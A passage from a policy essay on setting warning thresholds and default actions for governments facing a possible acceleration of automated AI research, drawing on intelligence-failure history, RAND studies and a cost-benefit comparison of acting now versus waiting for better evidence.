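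In Roulston and Smith's simplest model, people become less willing to respond as the warning threshold falls, so the best threshold is about 58% even if responding costs almost nothing. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. An AI trigger may be able to use a lower threshold because its audience is a few officials, who can agree in advance that most early alarms will be false. Roulston and Smith also think forecasters should give the probability itself and leave the decision to others.

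Officials can lose credibility after a single mistake. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) describes how Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, was wrong about the danger of war in May 1973 and could not persuade his colleagues when he was right that October. Warnings that are right when given can also look false if the attacker then delays. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, and after these apparent false alarms the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces for the real attack on 10 May 1940.

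A warning can look false because the response to it worked. If a government slows automated research and no disaster follows, critics will say there was never any danger. Officials should therefore write down beforehand what they expect to see if the action works. If people later lose trust in the warnings, the signs are slower responses to each alarm and demands for more evidence than the trigger requires.

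A missed warning can make officials too quick to see the next threat. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 surprised many American officials, who then feared that Romania would be next, although there was almost no sign of a Soviet buildup on its border. Officials who set an AI threshold just after a shock would probably set it too low.

### When a threshold speeds up the race

A threshold that triggers limits gives companies a reason to do their riskiest work before they reach it. They might bring forward a training run or buy chips early. Publicly announcing that the threshold has been crossed could also prompt a rival country to speed up its own work. Signs of these problems would include a burst of activity just before a measurement date, or faster spending abroad after an alarm.

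The trigger can be designed to give companies less reason to hide an acceleration or to hurry before limits take effect. If the limits apply to every company at a similar level, a company that honestly reports an acceleration does not lose its lead to a competitor. The early stages can consist of inspection and protection, which give companies less reason to hurry than a coming limit on research. Inspectors can also check at irregular intervals. None of these measures restrains a foreign rival, so a government that plans to announce that the threshold has been crossed needs to decide first what reassurance it will offer.

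### When a warning leads to no decision

Most of the classic warning failures happened after the evidence had arrived. Betts blames major failures mainly on leaders' psychology rather than on analysts who missed the data, and notes that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Grabo writes that a policymaker "must know that he has been warned" and must trust the people warning him enough to act.

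*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists several reasons leaders are surprised despite warnings. The warning may come too early, concern something that seems unlikely, or compete with a more immediate crisis. Leaders may also ignore experts whose warning does not suit their plans. Each of these could easily happen with AI, because a useful warning has to come while the technology still seems manageable.

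This failure tends to look like diligence, as officials ask for another study, call another meeting or wait for the next model. A deadline with a default action makes delay harder. For example, if the commerce secretary did nothing for seven days, the specialists would go in automatically, and the secretary would have to give written reasons to call them back. A default suits measures that a government can reverse, but would be far too dangerous for anything resembling an attack.

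The official also needs to hear about disagreement. Grabo warns against a consensus that hides a wide spread of opinion, because the minority has often been right. A briefing that reports only the median forecast of an acceleration would not show that informed people's forecasts differ by years.

Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. For example, a trigger might produce a clear alarm and a prompt decision, but the response might arrive a month late. Reviewing each step separately would show which one to fix.

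### Acting without waiting for a sign

A measure that takes longer than any likely warning time should not depend on a trigger. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software. If a government started that work only when a sign appeared 12 months before the danger, it would finish two years late. The group also estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how others use AI chips. A field that small cannot grow quickly when two governments suddenly want an agreement.

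Some measures can also pass the probability test before any sign appears. At a starting probability of 10%, any measure with a C:B ratio below 1:9 is worth taking now. A "no-regret" measure is one that would be worthwhile even without an acceleration, so its C is zero or negative and it passes the test however low the probability. Fixing software flaws may qualify, because ordinary criminals exploit them too.

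Several RAND researchers argue for preparation of this kind:

- Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the underlying forces but had mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes.
- Frelinger and Mueller designed their AGI Rideout strategy to work whatever course AI takes. It neither tries to win the race nor restricts its pace, and it aims to leave future leaders with as many choices as possible.
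- Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. A country that limits their cost could then gain more from AI over time than one that developed it first.
- Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, recommend no-regret steps while accepting that AI's effects may come more slowly than enthusiasts expect.

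Jackson's argument is the hardest for a skeptic to dismiss because it depends on accidents that already happen rather than on a forecast of rapid self-improvement.

Standing measures still require money and officials' time. Fist and colleagues propose a larger budget for the government's AI testing center and $80 million a year for early detection of new pathogens, and these are two of their 23 recommendations. Betts doubts many remedies for intelligence failure because officials' time is scarce. He considers planning for the worst case a mixed blessing at best, because such remedies create new problems as they solve old ones.

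Fist and colleagues try to limit these downsides with five tests. A measure should target only research that could do serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be cheap or useful even if automated research proves unlikely. It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. Their list of measures still includes tighter controls on chipmaking equipment for China, which a government that hopes for an agreement with Beijing may well regret.

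### When it is better to wait

Waiting is valuable if better evidence will arrive in time to use it. Suppose the first sign has raised the probability to 23%. In three months, a more accurate test will detect 80% of true cases and give a false alarm in 5% of others, but the delay will reduce the benefit of acting by a third. Acting on a false alarm loses 1 unit. The table compares the expected gain from acting now with that from waiting and acting only if the test is positive.

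| Measure | Act now | Wait for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, with C:B of 1:9 | Gain of 1.29 | Gain of 1.06 |
| Costly, with C:B of 1:1 | Loss of 0.54 | Gain of 0.08 |

The government should take cheap measures at once, such as hiring specialists, whose appointments can end. Waiting makes most sense for measures that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as a long halt to research or an attack.

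As with the Thames Barrier, a government can wait only until one full response time before the consequence. If the consequence is 36 months away, a government that needs to review the evidence and then hire a team could wait for at least four more of Anthropic's risk reports before it had to begin. If it is six months away, the date for starting has already passed, and only measures that officials have already prepared can be in place in time.
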